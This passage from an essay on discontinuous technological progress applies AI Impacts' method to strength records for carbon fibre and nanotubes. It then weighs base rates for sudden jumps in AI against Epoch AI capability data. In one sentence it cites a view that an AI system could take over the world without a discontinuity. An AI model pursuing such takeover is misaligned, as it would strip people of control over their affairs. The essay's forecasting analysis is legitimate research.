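A fairer comparison for anyone who wants to make a cable is between one continuous fibre and another. The record then goes from T300 and T1000 to T1100G in 2014, T1200 in 2023 and the rolled nanotube fibre of 2024, at 8.2 GPa:

previous rate = (8.0 − 3.53) ÷ (2023 − 1971) = 0.086 GPa a year

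discontinuity = (8.2 − 8.0) ÷ 0.086 − 1 = 1.3 years

With an exponential trend, the result is about half a year. Nanotube fibres did improve quickly compared with earlier nanotube fibres. In 2020 a group at Rice University reached 4.2 GPa, and one of its researchers told Composites Today (*No Limit Yet for Carbon Nanotube Fibres*, 2020) that another doubling would take them past the strongest fibres on the market. Four years later, a different group reached roughly twice the Rice group's strength. But carbon fibre had also become stronger, and the overall record rose by only 2.5 per cent.

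One older value could change this result. In 2018, Rufan Zhang gave a range for earlier nanotube fibres that went up to 8.8 GPa, higher than the 2024 fibre. If the value is dated to 2018, it is 10 to 18 years ahead of trend, a moderate discontinuity. But it probably belongs to very short samples of the fibre that Koziol, Vilatela and colleagues spun directly from a gas in *High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Fiber* (2007). If it is dated to 2007, it is 8 to 13 years behind trend, because the trend from T300 to T1000 was steep and nothing had beaten T1000 for 21 years.

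The nanotube fibres are also laboratory samples, while the carbon fibres are products. In March 2026, CGTN's *China develops ultra-strong, cutting-edge carbon fiber material* reported production of a T1200-grade fibre at the hundred-ton level. A series restricted to fibres made at that scale would not yet include any nanotube fibres. *Carbon nanotubes as engineering fibres*, an earlier post on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, suggested seeing nanotube fibres as continued incremental progress, alongside Kevlar and carbon fibre, and this view has held up well for tensile strength.

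### Strength per weight

Dividing strength by density barely changes the result for the single nanotube. Its outer layer has a specific strength of 28, against 3.8 for Zylon, the best continuous fibre on that measure in 2000. If the trend starts from T300, the nanotube is 368 years ahead of a linear trend and 84 years ahead of an exponential one, so the jump is again large on the first and moderate on the second. The mistaken but widely copied figure of 46 would raise the exponential result to 105 years and make the jump look large on both. Calculated over its full cross-section, the tube's specific strength is about 2, which is not a record.

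For continuous fibres, density does change the verdict. The rolled nanotube fibre is only slightly stronger than T1200 but much lighter. Assuming that T1200 has a density of 1.8, like Toray's similar grades, its specific strength is 4.4, compared with 5.8 for the nanotube fibre:

linear: (5.8 − 4.44) ÷ 0.0469 − 1 = 28 years

exponential: ln(5.8 ÷ 4.44) ÷ 0.0153 − 1 = 16 years

This is the most stable of the positive results. The jump equals 19 to 37 years of progress if the trend starts with glass in 1939, and 58 to 73 years if it starts with gel-spun polyethylene in 1983, because progress after polyethylene was slow. The 8.8 GPa samples of 2007 already had a specific strength of at least 6.2, assuming they were no denser than the rolled fibre. Counting them would move the jump to 2007 and make it 12 to 28 years.

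The jump still isn't secure. Zhang and colleagues also list a laboratory fibre made of aramid, the polymer family that includes Kevlar, with long nanotubes added. It reached 7.0 GPa, and at Kevlar's density its specific strength would be about 4.8. Entering it just before the rolled nanotube fibre cuts that fibre's lead to between 11 and 18 years, barely above the threshold. The jump also rests on one team's fibre, because other nanotube fibres have lower specific strength. *Continuous carbon nanotube fiber with an extremely high average specific strength*, by Niu, He and colleagues, reports an average of 4.1, which is below the estimate for T1200.

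### Kevlar and early carbon fibre

Kevlar, the only strong fibre on AI Impacts' list of suggestions, did not break the earlier trend in tensile strength. Glass had reached 3.7 GPa about forty years earlier, and Kevlar's 4.2 GPa was less than the slow trend from steel to glass would have reached by 1979. T300 was weaker than glass, so it did not break the trend either.

Kevlar arguably broke the trend in specific strength (strength per unit of weight). It was 28 years ahead of a linear trend that runs from steel through glass to T300, but only 5 years ahead of an exponential one. With the more commonly quoted strength of 3.6 GPa, Kevlar was 11 years ahead of the linear trend and not ahead of the exponential one. T300 set a record in specific strength, but it came after a 32-year gap and was behind both trends.

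T1000 looks like a moderate discontinuity in tensile strength, equal to 37 to 71 years of progress at the earlier rate, if the series goes straight from Kevlar to T1000. This is uncertain because the grades in between are undated. If T800H came first, part of the increase from 4.2 to 6.37 GPa had already happened, and strength rose over several product launches.

### Is any of these jumps robust?

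Probably no material broke the earlier trend. AI Impacts' finished study of superconductors found a robust jump in a material property, and the strength records fall well short of it.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* uses records from a University of Cambridge teaching resource, most of which the researchers checked against other sources. The record temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, which they treated as a linear trend. A year later it reached 93 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

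That result also depends on the choice of curve. An exponential through the same endpoints, which AI Impacts did not use, would make the jump only 33 years, less than the 44 years for the nanotube against carbon fibre. The superconductor is still the more convincing case, because people had followed one well-defined quantity for 75 years, across many materials, and progress had been slow and fairly regular, with smaller jumps of 14 years in 1941 and 26 in 1986. With tensile strength, someone has to decide whether a sample a few micrometres long belongs in the same series as a spool of fibre.

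Nanotubes also differed from superconductors in how the results compared with theory. Before 1986, the accepted theory of superconductivity seemed to put the limit at around 30 kelvin, so 93 kelvin was a shock. For nanotubes, theory had predicted very high strengths before anyone pulled one apart, and Yu and colleagues had to explain why their tubes were weaker than expected.

The superconducting record also sped up more afterwards than the strength records did, rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. The record for single nanotubes, leaving out the doubtful 150 GPa figure, rose by about 3.3 GPa a year from 2000 to 2018, roughly three times the pace between the graphite whisker and the first nanotube. Progress in continuous fibres slowed from 0.19 GPa a year between T300 and T1000 to about 0.05 GPa a year between T1000 and the nanotube fibre of 2024.

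## What would a result on materials add to a base rate for AI?

A result on materials would add very little. AI Impacts investigated 38 trends, and 12 of them (32 per cent) had at least one discontinuity that was both large and robust. If tensile strength became the thirty-ninth trend, the share would change by less than two percentage points whatever the verdict:

without a large robust jump: 12 ÷ 39 = 30.8 per cent

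with one: 13 ÷ 39 = 33.3 per cent

The 32 per cent is far less certain than that. Even if the 38 trends were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 47 per cent. It would take 82 more trends without a jump to bring the share down to 10 per cent.

The trends also overlap. AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities across 20 of them, of which 14 were large and robust. Only ten events produced those 14, because one event can set a record in several trends. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, counts once for passengers and once for military payloads. Four of the ten events come from three trends, all about speed across the Atlantic. Materials would overlap in the same way, since one nanotube can set records for both tensile strength and specific strength.

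Finding no jump in tensile strength records would not be surprising either. The average trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or about 0.12 from 1900 to 2024. The expected number for strength is probably somewhat higher, since most of the jumps AI Impacts found came after 1800, but no jump would still be the most likely result.

The yearly rate is also more useful for forecasting AI than the 32 per cent, which is the share of trends that jumped at some point in the period studied. For structure heights, that period is thousands of years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a large robust jump within 20 years is about 2 per cent.

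### A biased sample and an alternative

AI Impacts mostly chose trends that looked likely to jump, so it describes its figures as a loose upper bound, and the share of ordinary technologies that jump is presumably lower. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Adding tensile strength would not correct the selection bias, because nanotubes are an obvious place to look for a jump.

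Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called the discontinuity big for 12 technologies, or 24 per cent of the list. These include aviation, printing, radar, transistors and aluminium production. He put nanotechnology among the 18 that probably had none.

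Sempere guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That makes 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to 10. To estimate timing, he left out printing and measured how long each of the other 11 technologies took to reach its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from when the technology began, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying that by the 10 per cent gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

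His method covers technologies that lack good data, but it relies heavily on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. For AI, he raised the 10 per cent to about 30 per cent and the yearly chance to about 2 per cent, based on his forecasting experience rather than a formula. Another historical trend could justify only a much smaller adjustment.

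A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had filtered its cases in stages. It started with technologies that someone had suggested, did some quick research and kept the promising ones. It then collected data, looked for jumps of more than ten years, and finally picked out those that were especially large and did not depend much on the method. The 32 per cent is the share of promising cases that passed the last two stages. Sempere's 24 per cent is roughly the share of all technologies that would have counted as promising in the first place. If so, the two figures should be multiplied:

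0.24 × 0.32 = 0.077, or about 8 per cent

AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Excluding the one technology that Sempere had rated only a "maybe" leaves three out of seven, or 43 per cent, which would raise the product to about 10 per cent. The researcher still suspected that the true rate was lower, because some categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies and a jump in any of them would count. Sempere then compared broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each. He also pointed out that eight cases are too few to distinguish 32 per cent from 43 per cent.

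### Strength is a feature, not a measure of value

AI Impacts also classifies its measures by how closely they match what people want from a technology. A feature is desirable but not the main purpose, like the size of a ship. A performance proxy roughly measures the purpose, like the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. A value proxy also accounts for costs, like the real price of books. The group separates technical measures, which concern basic physical quantities, from measures of products, industries and society.

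| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | Real price of books | 8 | 1 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust. They suggest that features jump more often than performance does, although six performance trends is a small sample.

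Tensile strength in a laboratory is a technical feature. Adding it to that row would change the share with a substantial jump from four in eight to four or five in nine. That is a bigger shift than in the overall figure, but the sample is much smaller.

A jump in laboratory strength also might not change what people can build, because a cable has to be long, durable and affordable as well as strong. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

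### Smooth curves and abrupt effects

Some critics consider this approach nearly useless for judging risk, because anyone who searches enough records can find a measure that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, but the pandemic hardly felt gradual. European shipbuilders improved their ships step by step, but the Aztecs didn't experience that gradual progress. For these critics, whether a change departs from a trend matters less than whether the people it affects have time to decide how to respond.

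Sempere replied that he had not tried to make everything look smooth, and had still found 12 big discontinuities. He counted radar as one, although it went through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was very fast and German submarines became much less effective.

Sometimes a smooth curve can even help predict an abrupt effect. Grace explains that aircraft had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first aircraft to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, and thinks that someone following the speed of rockets could have forecast the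 jump. Strong fibres might have a similar threshold, since a space elevator would become practical only above a certain specific strength.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers whether such thresholds make a jump likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It argues that value should usually rise more smoothly than technical measures do. Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. If existing guns reach only 100 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster one. Bullet speed would then jump, but buyers would gain little because the new gun would cost so much more. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence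 supports it. The argument also works only if people see the threshold coming.

The critics are right that a low base rate for discontinuities does not make sudden upheaval unlikely. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, since people often confuse the two. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, accepts that a small group or an AI system could take over the world without any discontinuity, though she thinks this is less likely.

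### What AI's own record adds

AI Impacts published its conclusion about AI in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020. It knew of no compelling argument to expect a large discontinuity in AI beyond the base rate for all technologies, which it called extremely low, but it considered the question open because many other thinkers disagreed. The page still mentions only about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years, although the project had found many more by April 2020. Grace wrote that month that large discontinuities had turned out to be more common than she had thought, so "extremely low" may be too strong.

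The page covers eleven arguments that AGI is a special case. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so that finding it would bring a huge advance at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities are still rare. Another is that AI will help improve AI, so each improvement will speed up the next. AI Impacts answers that such feedback loops are common but seldom run fast enough or far enough to dominate. It concedes that a very fast loop would look much like a discontinuity from the outside.

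AI Impacts also said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress had shown a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Neither of the two AI trends in its project, chess ratings and image recognition, had one. Newer data show a clear acceleration, but no jump of ten years.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically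 and companies have focused their training. The fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the result for its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 166, close to the same trend (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

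Epoch's scores make it possible to calculate the 2024 jump by AI Impacts' method. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from June 2024. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 136.6 that September:

previous rate = (130.0 − 126.2) ÷ 1.27 = 3.0 points a year

discontinuity = (136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = 2.0 years

Epoch's fitted lines use all the records instead of two endpoints and give a smaller jump of about nine months. An exponential version would mean little because the index has no natural zero.

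Both results are far below ten years, but a ten-year jump is almost impossible on a scale that moves this fast. At six points a year, it would take a rise of 60 points in one release, while the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 40. AI Impacts' measure makes jumps look largest where earlier progress was slowest, as with the pyramids, so AI could change a great deal within a few years without a substantial discontinuity.

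Individual models can still be well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well AI can build attacks on software, and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. That lead is big for the field, but it is about one-seventeenth of the ten-year threshold.

High scores on these tests do not guarantee practical value. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

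The change in AI's growth rate may be more informative than the size of the jump. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. AI's acceleration in 2024 looks more like the one exception, since progress sped up sharply but the jump was worth at most two years of progress.
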